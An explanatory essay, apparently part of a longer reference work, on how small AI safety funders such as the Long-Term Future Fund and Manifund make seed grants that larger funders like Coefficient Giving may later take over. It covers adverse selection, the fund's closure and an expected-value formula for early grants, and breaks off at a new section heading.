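# Seed funding and scale-up funding in AI safety: how small funders start projects that larger funders take over

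## The theory and what it assumes

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Donations fund much of the work outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, while several other funds give less than $10 million a year. Some of these smaller funds see their role as making seed grants, which are small, early grants to people or projects with little or no track record. They expect larger funders to follow with scale-up funding, the bigger sums that expand a project once it has shown results. A takeover happens when a larger funder, a company or a government becomes the project's main supporter. Together these steps form a theory of change, which is an explanation of how an action is supposed to lead, step by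 step, to its intended result.

Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small fund that ran from 2017 to August 2026, stated this theory most plainly in a forum comment. He was replying to a critical post, Nicolae's *Review of Past Grants* (2024). Zhang wrote that he and his colleagues mostly saw their job as "seed funding for long-tail, potentially highly impactful projects", particularly in AI safety. Long-tail projects are the many small, unusual ones that large funders rarely see or assess. Most achieve little, but a few may achieve a great deal. Open Philanthropy, other foundations, corporate AI labs or "maybe governments one day" could then take on the projects worth expanding. He called this the fund's "implicit theory of change".

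### The dispute over a video game

Nicolae had gone through the public grants database of EA Funds, which housed LTFF, to see what the grants had produced. In July 2022, LTFF had approved $100,000 for the company Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let its operators switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The company had released only a city-building simulator, in 2020, and had since abandoned it.

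Nicolae also argued that even a finished game would have added little to two popular 2017 videos on the same problem, and that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives elsewhere. Nicolae reported worse cases in the database: digital creators who had published almost nothing, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers without papers. In Nicolae's view, donors gave to the fund expecting analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed studies of global health programmes.

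Zhang set out to correct this expectation. He put LTFF's average grant at about $40,000, from memory, and GiveWell's at over $5 million, from his reading of an online table of its grants. His LTFF figure is close to the average of about $37,000 in the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, in which Bergal, Zhang and colleagues recorded $12.16 million paid out over 327 grants. His two figures differ by a factor of more than 100, and he guessed that the effort behind each grant differed by even more. LTFF would have to be 100 times as efficient as GiveWell to match its rigour, and he said it was not. He added that more effort would not have made LTFF as rigorous, because work on the long-term future has almost no randomised trials to draw on and people often cannot tell whether an action helps or harms.

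A small fund would want a theory like this one because nobody can spend months studying a $40,000 grant, so the case for making the grant has to rest largely on what it might lead to.

Others in the thread under *Review of Past Grants* defended the fund by appealing to hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants will fail because it expects a few large successes to justify the whole portfolio. The grant's primary evaluator conceded that the grant looked bad in retrospect and would probably not be approved again, but called failure the default outcome for early entrepreneurial projects. The evaluator estimated that $100,000 buys two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates. The evaluator also noted that LTFF made the grant at the peak of a period of abundant money, some of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when good opportunities were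 hard to find.

One commenter argued that this defence has a limit. A funder can reasonably gamble on whether content will find an audience, since that is hard to predict, but there should be little doubt that the content will be made, and if many grantees deliver nothing, the vetting is probably at fault. Another LTFF grantmaker replied that, as far as they knew, the developer had put in the promised hours, but thought it might have been better to tie payments to stages of the work, which the fund had not done. Agreeing on such stages could double the time needed to evaluate an application, which is a lot of extra time for a fund making grants of this size.

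EA Funds warned donors that speculative grants might achieve nothing, and its risk page listed this separately from the risk that a grant does actual harm. Only the first risk fits the idea of a seed grant as a cheap bet. If a $40,000 grant achieves nothing, the funder loses the money and some staff time, but the damage from a harmful project isn't limited to that loss.

### Small funders and large ones

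Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives a rough picture of which funders might start projects and which might take them over. Manifund is itself a small funder and specialises in regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgement. The table covers AI safety giving where Manifund could separate it from a funder's other causes.

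| Funder | Founded | Usual grant size | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grew out of a partnership between GiveWell (2007) and Good Ventures (2011) | $12,000 to $160 million | $409 million (public grants only) | $1 billion (planned) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | Not published | None | $250 million (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | Not published | About $60 million | $200 million (estimate) |
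| Macroscopic | 2019 | $100,000 to $15 million | $30 million | Up to $100 million (planned, all causes) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | About $390,000 (2025 average) | $35 million | $64 million (main round, expected payout) |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 | $100 to $200,000 | Under $10,000 | $11 million (estimate) |
| Manifund | 2023 | Up to $500,000 | $6 million | $8 million (estimate) |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | 2017 | $10,000 to $150,000 | $1.2 million | $4 million (estimate) |

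Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and started making grants in earnest only in 2026.

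The mid-2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected giving for the year of $350 million for Longview, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million for BlueDot. These forecasts deserve little weight, but the evidence for a difference in scale is much firmer. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants for 2025 average about $1.8 million, some 44 times Zhang's figure for LTFF. In the same year, LTFF and Manifund together gave less than 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving gave, although LTFF had given $5 to $6 million a year until 2024.

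Small and larger funders are also less separate than the theory suggests. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and Moskovitz is paying for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. A project that moves from one of these funders to another may still be getting its money from the same source.

Six months after Nicolae's review, Todd (2024) offered individual donors a version of the same theory in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He argued that Open Philanthropy was large and short of staff time, so it could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. Smaller donors could act as "angel donors", finding promising organisations and passing them on to Open Philanthropy to expand. The term echoes "angel investors", private individuals who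 back companies before larger venture funds do.

Todd expected a single large funder to take over projects, but the same post describes work that this funder would not support. Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding and had recently stopped paying for several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. An angel donor who found an excellent project in one of those categories would have had no obvious larger funder to pass it to.

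### Five assumptions

Zhang's few sentences hold together only if five things are true.

1. Large funders miss good small projects. The likeliest reason is staff time. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran a small-grants programme called EA Grants, calculated in its *Effective Altruism Grants project update* that it gave out £600 for every hour its staff worked, against an estimated £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. At that second rate a £20,000 grant would earn about one hour of attention. LTFF's successor made a similar case in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*: a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and many institutional funders do not serve that size. The gap has an upper edge, however. Coefficient Giving's call for founders of September 2026 offers new organisations $200,000 and upwards. See "How small funds find and choose projects".

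2. Small funders can recognise those projects. Seeing more applications than a large foundation does is no help to a fund that chooses among them at random. By Zhang's own account LTFF could not rely on deep analysis, so its edge had to come from somewhere else, such as knowing the people and the subject. The evaluator's remark about 2022 adds a complication: if a fund lowers its standard when money is plentiful, then having won a grant tells a later funder less in a rich year than in a poor one. "How small funds find and choose projects" examines this as well.

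3. A small grant produces evidence. It has to yield something an outsider can inspect, such as a paper, a working tool or a group of users. The video game yielded nothing of the kind, but success can be just as hard to read. Commenters under *Review of Past Grants* argued over an earlier game about a paperclip-making AI, which drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of them knew of nobody whom it had brought into AI safety work. Another knew several people who had met safety ideas through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. With hundreds of thousands of players to go by, informed people still could not agree whether it had mattered. See "The expected value of a small early grant".

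4. A larger funder reads the evidence and acts on it. That funder needs staff to look, a remit that covers the work, and a decision before the project's runway ends, runway being the number of months a project can continue on the money it holds. Small funders can pass a name along, and they have done so at very different rates. EA Grants funded 22 candidates in its first selection and sent 11 more to Open Philanthropy. LTFF, over the 16 months that Bergal and colleagues covered, referred 2 grants to other funders while paying out 327. Those were referrals of applications, made before any seed money had produced results, so they show that a channel existed and say little about how well it carried evidence. See "How a large philanthropic funder takes over a project", "Takeover by AI companies, governments and investors" and "What happens when the takeover fails".

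5. Without the seed grant, the project would have started later or not at all. This is the question of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The answer depends on who else was giving. Outgoing LTFF managers, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, recalled few other funders in AI safety in 2017 and described several high-volume programmes by 2026, so an applicant whom the fund turned down in 2026 had more doors left to try. Delay has a cost of its own, since people who wait too long for money may take a safer job. See "Who gets the credit and who should pay".

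A weakness at any one step limits the whole chain. As an illustration, if each of the five assumptions held for four projects in five and the failures were unrelated, all of the assumptions would hold for about one project in three.

Some projects do appear to have started with a small funder and later won support from larger ones. Manifund's example in *Regranting in 2026* is ChinaTalk, a media outlet covering China. ChinaTalk was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding, starting in September 2023. It now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving, among others. This fits the theory, but it does not show whether the first grant led to the later funding or whether the later funders would have found ChinaTalk anyway. Manifund also has an interest in crediting the early grant. The section "How often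 early grants lead to scaled projects" covers the wider record.

The successor fund makes a stronger claim than Zhang did. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its team expects a wave of new philanthropic money and argues that the field has too few organisations to absorb it. They write that larger cheques to established organisations depend on the small first cheques that got those organisations started. This has often been true, but it does not mean that the first money must come from a specialist seed fund. A founder can also start with savings, consulting income (as ChinaTalk's founder did), or a large opening grant.

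### Small grants that need no takeover

LTFF had other reasons for making small grants. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by the fund's team, lists several needs that such a fund should meet, and most of them don't involve a larger funder at any stage.

Some projects don't need to grow. A researcher outside the major institutions may need a year's salary to finish one line of work, and if the result is good, the grant has succeeded even if the researcher never gets a team. Grants that support independent voices can also succeed without a larger funder taking over. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* presents funding from outside the AI companies as valuable because those companies increasingly influence the field, and that benefit would be lost if one of them took over the funding.

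Other grants pay for a person's change of career. BlueDot had made 95 of these by November 2026, averaging about $59,000, alongside 1,181 "rapid grants" for small projects and events, averaging about $3,000. When a career grant works, the recipient finds a job and an employer starts paying their salary. This differs from a takeover because no project has changed hands or been scaled up, even though a bigger institution picks up the cost. It makes sense to judge a career grant by whether the recipient went on to do useful work that they would not otherwise have done.

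Nicolae's list of disappointments grouped together career changers, independent researchers and a company making a product. Zhang's reply described the fund as a source of seed money, which fits some of those grants much better than others. It does not fit the video game especially well, because a finished game would have needed players more than a foundation to expand it, and no one in the thread named a larger funder who might have taken it on. Counting takeovers across all of LTFF's grants would therefore understate how well its seed grants did, because many of the others were never meant to be taken over. The fund's defenders can make the opposite error by saying afterwards that any grant that no larger funder took over was supposed to stay small. Only a record of each grant's purpose, made when the money is paid out, rules out both errors.

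## How small funds find and choose projects

Assessing a grant takes time whatever its size. Someone has to read the proposal, question the applicant, call a few people who know the work and write a recommendation. Suppose this takes 20 hours and staff time costs $100 an hour. The assessment then costs $2,000, which is 5 per cent of a $40,000 grant but only 0.05 per cent of a $4 million grant. A grantmaker working 1,800 hours a year could complete 90 assessments. The grants would total $3.6 million a year at $40,000 each, or $360 million at $4 million each. Funders do examine larger grants more closely, so the cost of assessment isn't completely fixed, but it shrinks far more slowly than the grant does.

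### Why large funders skip small grants

For a foundation with plenty of money, the 20 hours matter more than the $2,000. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker told applicants that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Spread over 1,800 hours, that is about $17,000 an hour. Twenty hours on a $40,000 grant would then displace more than $300,000 of other grants, so the small project would have to do about eight times as much good per dollar to be worth the time. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the displaced money usually stays in an account for another year, according to the post.

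Manifund's mid-2026 table of funders lists 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 234 grants by Manifund itself. Coefficient Giving gave more than 60 times as much money. It had about 70 people working on AI safety, while Manifund had one, helped by regrantors who choose many of its grants. The figures are partly guesses.

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, an online session with LTFF's managers, donors asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund LTFF's excellent projects if LTFF had some that it could not afford. One manager guessed that the Open Philanthropy team closest to LTFF's work made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or about 50 each. LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, or more than 160 each. The manager expected that if LTFF's applicants went to Open Philanthropy, they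 would wait many months or be told that it had no time and that they should try LTFF. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy, added that only one person there worked full time on technical AI safety grants.

Some small grants also carry risks out of proportion to their size. Caleb Parikh, who led LTFF in its last years, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the grants that most excited him also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy advocacy. An embarrassing $20,000 grant can also hurt a foundation's reputation as much as a $2 million one, even though the foundation had less to gain from it.

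By the same calculation, a small fund can justify $40,000 grants only if it spends far less than 20 hours deciding on each one. AI safety funds have tried two main ways to decide that quickly.

### Open applications

LTFF let anyone apply and gave the applications to part-time managers, most of whom worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund alongside other jobs. Parikh explained that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support, such as running organisations or doing safety research. They would already know which ideas were new and which people were good, so they would need less time to judge a proposal.

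The fund originally took applications in three rounds a year. After Bergal became chair in February 2021, the fund began accepting them at any time. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders missed, because those funders either ran fixed rounds or supported a narrower range of work. The change also coincided with a large rise in volume.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
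| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Total granted | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |

Applications roughly quadrupled while grants rose almost eightfold, so an applicant's chance of getting a grant nearly doubled. The totals don't show whether the applicants improved or the fund lowered its standard during the months when money was plentiful.

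The fund became slow to answer applicants. Its median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but in 2023 the mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants had waited a very long time. On its application form, the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks.

Bergal gave her own account of the problem when she announced in 2023 that she would step down. The managers all had other jobs and no real boss at the fund, and she found it hard to count on anyone, herself included, to keep regular hours or track deadlines. Rolling applications made this worse because each one had its own deadline, so managers could no longer plan around a few busy weeks. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 then brought in more applicants and left less money for them, which made each decision harder. Experienced managers left, and their replacements needed more of the chair's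 time. By then a single manager assessed most applications and Bergal reviewed them again, which made her a bottleneck.

Participants in the 2023 question session disagreed about how badly this reflected on the fund. One commenter argued that if LTFF could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. A manager thought this unfair after a fivefold rise in volume, and the commenter replied that the fund had had between eight months and two years to adapt. Parikh doubted that the other funders in the field were any faster. An experienced fundraiser guessed that about 80 per cent of foundations took longer than two months. That comparison favours LTFF, however, because a two-month wait that an established charity can usually survive may be too long for someone deciding whether to leave a job for an untested project.

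A former manager recommended hiring people with more time, even if they knew less about the subject. Bergal (abergal on the forum) was doubtful. Weaker evaluators had sometimes wanted to reject a grant that she thought could be really good, or had overlooked a serious problem. She could not easily tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the full application herself, which took up the time the extra help was supposed to save. She conceded that a faster process with somewhat worse decisions might be better overall.

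Despite its delays, the open form reached people whom the larger funder did not. Bergal estimated that only about 10 per cent of LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes, partly because Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research at the time. But an open form cannot find projects that nobody has thought of proposing, or capable people who have never considered applying.

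### Regranting

A Manifund regrantor usually gets at least $100,000 and can approve a grant without asking a committee. The money can reach the recipient within a week. Most regrantors are researchers or founders in AI safety. They can approach people as well as wait for proposals. For example, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000.

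Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that by mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. In the funding cycle that began in April 2025, about three-quarters of grants were for $10,000 or less. Many covered expenses that would be minor for a large foundation, such as a student's trip to present a paper or a few months of work on research software.

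Most of the money went elsewhere, though. The eight best-funded projects took more than half of the $2 million that regrantors gave in that cycle, and some of them were established groups. One was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an events venue. It received $135,000 from four regrantors. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the four, acknowledged that this was not the kind of work he had meant to support with his budget. Another, Thomas Larsen, explained that Lightcone could not get money from many of the usual sources. These grants filled a gap left by larger funders' preferences. Seed grants don't solve that problem, because the organisation has already grown and still has no larger funder to take over its funding.

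Regranting also suits busy experts better than an application queue. Regrantors pick the grants they are most excited about, as Bergal pointed out, while an LTFF manager had to work through whatever came in. Adam Gleave, a former LTFF manager, later took on a Manifund budget. But Bergal guessed that if LTFF switched to regranting, it would miss a number of good projects that came in through its application form. Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's website, but no regrantor has to read it, so an applicant whom none of them knows may get no answer.

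The two funds also treated privacy differently. Manifund publishes its grants and often the regrantor's reasons. This can help a recipient raise more money, as Manifund believes happened with the research group Timaeus, but it also prevents applicants from explaining private difficulties in confidence. Bergal ended LTFF's rule that every grant must be made public because she thought the change gave the fund access to better opportunities. As a result, outsiders could no longer check the full record.

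### Projects that other funders have turned down

In June 2025 Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*. He wrote that the project had fallen into a gap between existing funders, so there was no "adverse selection" in funding it. Adverse selection occurs when better-informed people have already taken the better options, leaving a buyer or funder with worse-than-average ones. A small fund runs this risk whenever it considers a project that has been seeking money for some time.

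A grantmaker's essay, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), applies the winner's curse, a concept from auction theory, to grantmaking. The winning bidder in an auction is usually the one who valued the item most, and has often overestimated it. Similarly, a funder who likes a project much more than other funders do should suspect a mistake.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 out of 100 projects are good. A large funder reviews all 100 and funds 16 of the good ones and 8 of the rest. That leaves 76 projects for the small fund, of which only 4 are good, or 1 in 19. Suppose instead that the large funder has time to review only 20 projects, picked at random, and judges them equally well. It leaves about 95, of which about 17 are good. That is more than 1 in 6, close to the original 1 in 5. How much a small fund should worry therefore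 depends on how many projects the large funder has examined.

Zhang made the case for worrying in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), which lists anonymised projects that a grantmaker, usually LTFF, had rejected. One academic had proposed an apparently new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that the approach was common there. Some applicants had produced nothing, or nothing very good, with an earlier grant. In other cases Zhang found serious reasons to doubt the applicant's integrity, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Many of the projects later got funding elsewhere. Several donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident LTFF would fund it and they could act faster, but LTFF had already rejected some of those projects.

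A new funder usually cannot find this out from public sources. Zhang's reasons for keeping rejections private included confidential information, the time needed to write explanations and fear of putting off promising applicants. He also worried that other funders would copy a published verdict, although he called LTFF's choices highly subjective. In one of his own examples, which supports that description, another funder paid for a project while he was still looking into some mild concerns about the applicant. That funder apparently didn't do the same checks, and as far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true.

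Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied by questioning how much a seed funder should care about this. He argued, in line with hits-based giving, that avoiding bad bets matters less than catching the rare great one. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that a grant can also do harm, for instance by funding outreach by someone who alienates the audience. Having many independent funders makes such harm more likely, because a harmful project gets funded if even one of them misjudges it.

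Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth -100 each and the rest are worth roughly nothing, so funding all of them yields +600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth -1,000 each, so funding all of them yields -1,000 and careful screening is essential. Chen believed that the first set was closer to reality, and that the best projects often look unpromising at the start. He mentioned that two well-known programmes had turned down Manifold, a prediction-market company he had co-founded, before another gave it a grant. The example shows that good judges can miss a success, but not how often projects do serious harm, and the choice between Chen's two sets depends on how often they do.

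A large funder's refusal may also reflect the funder's circumstances more than the project's merits. Bergal wrote in the 2023 question session that she would not conclude much from Open Philanthropy's failure to fund something, because its grantmakers were so short of time. A commenter on the 2026 recruitment post, who had served as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five respected organisations that could each use another $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving had not supplied it. The post's author declined to discuss particular groups but gave several general reasons why a good organisation might still need money. It might want a wider range of donors, it might be waiting for a review that no one had time to carry out, or its need might have arisen after its last grant. Only one of the author's main reasons concerned the value of the work, namely that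 extra money might do some good but less than Coefficient Giving required.

The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to ask applicants or other funders. One commenter on Zhang's examples suggested that every application form ask about earlier rejections. Chen thought that checking with other funders made sense for grants above about $50,000 but slowed down smaller ones too much, and Manifund had checked for about 2 of its first 20 grants. Another commenter worried that private checks could spread one grantmaker's passing doubt to other funders without the applicant ever hearing of it. It seems reasonable for funders to share facts that others cannot easily discover, such as a broken agreement, and to let each funder judge the quality of the idea for itself.

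### Money within a circle

Both methods of choosing rely on personal knowledge, so they favour people whom grantmakers or their friends already know. When the regrantor Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, he wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion of it. Larsen backed another small team after several people he trusted praised it.

A former LTFF manager criticised the fund in 2023 as part of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision. The manager had left because of duties on the board of the fund's parent charity after FTX collapsed, and decided not to return because of this scepticism. A commenter raised a similar concern about LTFF's final grants in 2026. A partner organisation had waived its fees to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest, but the commenter thought bias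 was the more important risk, because in such a small field many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

Neither critic offered figures, and some closeness is hard to avoid, since knowing people allows an expert to decide quickly. But this closeness weakens the theory, because long-tail projects are supposed to be the ones that large funders rarely see, and a small fund that finds its projects through the same friends and institutions will miss many of them too. Open applications help only partly, because the manager who reads a stranger's proposal will often ask acquaintances about it. Manifund's public notes at least let readers see some of these ties. Larsen's note on Lightcone, for example, included a conflict-of-interest statement.

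### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026. Parikh, speaking only for himself, first explained that he had doubts about grantmaking as a full-time job. He thought the field needed people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked more than it needed the extra evaluators that many in AI safety wanted to handle the money they expected to arrive. He believed that full-time grantmakers rarely develop such insight because they spend too little time doing research or building organisations. He and the other managers also had work that seemed more valuable to them, including Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders give jointly. Finally, he cited the legal difficulties, which had gradually led him to consider only grants that the Centre for Effective Altruism could easily handle.

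Parikh mentioned the many newer programmes for small grants, but his reasons for leaving were about how the managers wanted to spend their time and the institution they worked in. He did not claim that small projects had stopped needing money. About $0.9 million of LTFF's remaining $3.7 million went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and the old managers kept control of most of the rest.

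They did not pass on the name. Parikh thought LTFF's record came mostly from particular people's judgement, and that a new team would have to earn its own. If he is right, a larger funder that trusted LTFF's choices cannot simply transfer that trust to LTFF's successor.

The new fund takes the opposite approach to staffing and has a full-time head. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, its grants will rarely exceed $300,000. The fund's main argument is that the field has too few organisations that can put new money to use. The team points out that AI safety has built many courses and fellowships to train people but has done less to start the organisations that would employ them. It also argues that more people will try to found organisations if they can get early money quickly and don't have to spend months raising funds while turning down a secure job.

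This argument is plausible, but the fund has no track record yet to support it. Giving What We Can lists the fund in its donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds* (2026), but has not yet evaluated it. The fund's team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, including progress on response times. Those response times will be an early test of whether full-time staff can solve the problem that LTFF's part-time experts could not.

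### Large funders start founding organisations

Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, has moved into early-stage funding. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its head of AI safety and biosecurity grants reported that commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building had more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that staff time remained the main limit. The organisation had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved two large grants for ideas that no small fund had tested first: an initial $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, approved 12 days after the first conversation, and $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation, as an opening bet.

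Coefficient Giving is seeking more such founders through *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The project includes talent scouts, pitch events and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also identify gaps in the field and recruit people to fill them. According to the recruitment post, this takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make room for it. Longview has moved in the same direction with its *Frontier AI Fund*, which supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and can seed new ones.

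The old funding gap has largely closed for well-known scientists and senior employees of AI companies. Very small grants have also become easier to get. BlueDot's rapid grants already outnumber the roughly 820 grants that LTFF made in nine years. The remaining need is mostly between these two groups, and includes founders with no reputation yet who need $50,000 for a first attempt, and projects that do not match any gap on a large funder's list. Manifund, BlueDot's larger grants, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund each cover part of this range, so an unknown founder in 2026 has several places to try.

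### The money that may be coming

Much of the argument for new seed funds rests on a forecast by Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, that fortunes made in AI would soon provide hundreds of billions of dollars for charity. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent share of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Ransohoff estimated the extra giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes, as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026).

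Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, and the political theorist Rob Reich examined this forecast in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026). Berger thought that $400 billion in assets and a spending rate of about 10 per cent a year, or $40 billion, were reasonable rough figures, but he stressed that both depended on the value of two volatile companies. Reich noted that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion on the same assets. He also thought the estimate could be far too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend quickly.

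An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the money needs no new institutions, since the 1.8 million nonprofits in the United States already spend roughly $600 billion in donations a year. This is a strong argument for charity as a whole, and Berger made a similar one. It is weaker for AI safety, which has few established organisations and where Berger expected historically large growth in giving.

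If the money does arrive, large funders will have more to allocate per hour of staff time, so they will find it even harder to justify spending that time on a $40,000 grant. This strengthens the case for small funds. But small funds will also have more to spend, which may lead their evaluators to lower their standards, as it may have done in 2022.

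## The expected value of a small early grant

A seed grant resembles a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at an agreed price. A small sum pays for a pilot, which gives some idea of whether the project works. A funder can then spend much more, or stop if the results are bad.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, show how much an early test can be worth. In their example, a startup needs $11 million and has a 1 per cent chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so an investor should turn it down. Suppose the investor can pay for a test first. One time in ten, the result is good and the startup's chance of success rises to 10 per cent. Otherwise, the chance falls to zero. After a good result, investing $11 million has an expected return of $100 million, a gain of $89 million.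 Since this happens one time in ten, the test is worth up to $8.9 million.

The test is valuable because nine times in ten it saves the investor from spending the $11 million. It does not improve the startup, whose overall chance of success is still 1 per cent. The test's value also depends on how much the result changes the estimated chance of success. If good results came up twice as often but raised the chance only to 5 per cent, the test would be worth $7.8 million. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing.

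Cheap tests also make expensive projects easier to justify. If the test in the example cost $5.5 million, the investor could afford a second stage costing up to $45 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite estimates that the cost of an early trial of an internet business fell from $5 million to less than $50,000 by 2015. They connect this fall to the rise of small investors who make many bets with little checking, much as small grantmakers do.

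In their example, however, the investor who pays for the test also decides whether to go ahead. Under Zhang's theory, a small fund pays for the test and a larger funder makes that decision, so the small fund has bought an option that only the larger funder can use.

### Building the formula

Let s be the cost of a seed grant, including staff time, and p the chance that the pilot succeeds, meaning that its results are good enough to justify expansion. Let N be the value of the expanded project. If every successful pilot grew, the expected gain from the grant would be:

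p × N − s

Under this theory, though, a successful pilot grows only if a larger funder takes it over. If the chance of this is h, the expected gain falls to:

p × h × N − s

Some projects would have started and grown even without the seed grant, perhaps on the founder's savings or another fund's money. If the chance of this is c, only the remaining share of the value counts:

**Expected gain = (1 − c) × p × h × N − s**

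This section states all amounts in a common unit, a dollar of value, which is the good that a funder could do by spending one more dollar on its next-best grant.

N is easy to overstate because the larger funder's money could have done good elsewhere. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on a project that does $15 million worth of good. The same money would have done $10 million worth of good through its other grants, so N is $5 million. A seed fund that claimed the full $15 million would triple its apparent return. If the foundation takes over projects that are only slightly better than its other options, N is close to zero, even if the projects are excellent. N should also be an average over all the expanded projects, including those that disappoint.

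The following example is invented, but the grant size is realistic. EA Funds reports that LTFF has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $43,000, costing $4.3 million in total. Five pilots succeed (p = 5 per cent), and each expanded project has a net value of $5 million. Half of that value would have come about anyway (c = 50 per cent). If larger funders take over 60 per cent of the successes (h = 60 per cent), three projects grow and the seed fund's return is $7.5 million, which is $3.2 million more than it spent. If h is only 30 per cent, the return is $3.75 million, which is $0.55 million less than it spent. The fund breaks even when h is about 34 per cent.

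The fund picked equally good projects in both cases, so whether its money did more good than it could have done elsewhere depended entirely on the larger funders.

The result is just as sensitive to the other terms. If p were 2 per cent instead of 5, the return at h = 60 per cent would be $3 million, which is less than the grants cost. No grantmaker can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance by reading a proposal.

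The value of c is also hard to judge. A fund might estimate that half of its grantees would have found other money, but the founders whose projects later grow are probably the ones who would have found it most easily. If c is 80 per cent for those founders, the return at h = 60 per cent again falls to $3 million. However, the formula understates the return when another seed fund would have paid for the same pilot, because it leaves out the benefit of freeing that fund's money for something else.

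The formula also assigns no value to a failed pilot. This is reasonable when nobody would have expanded the project without a pilot, but sometimes a large funder is ready to start with a large grant. Coefficient Giving's first grant to Tsimerman's institute, for instance, was $10 million, with no small trial beforehand. If a cheap pilot had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a fatal flaw in a plan of that size, it would save $500,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of delay. But a $43,000 pilot may be too small to expose such a flaw.

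### Value without a takeover, and harm

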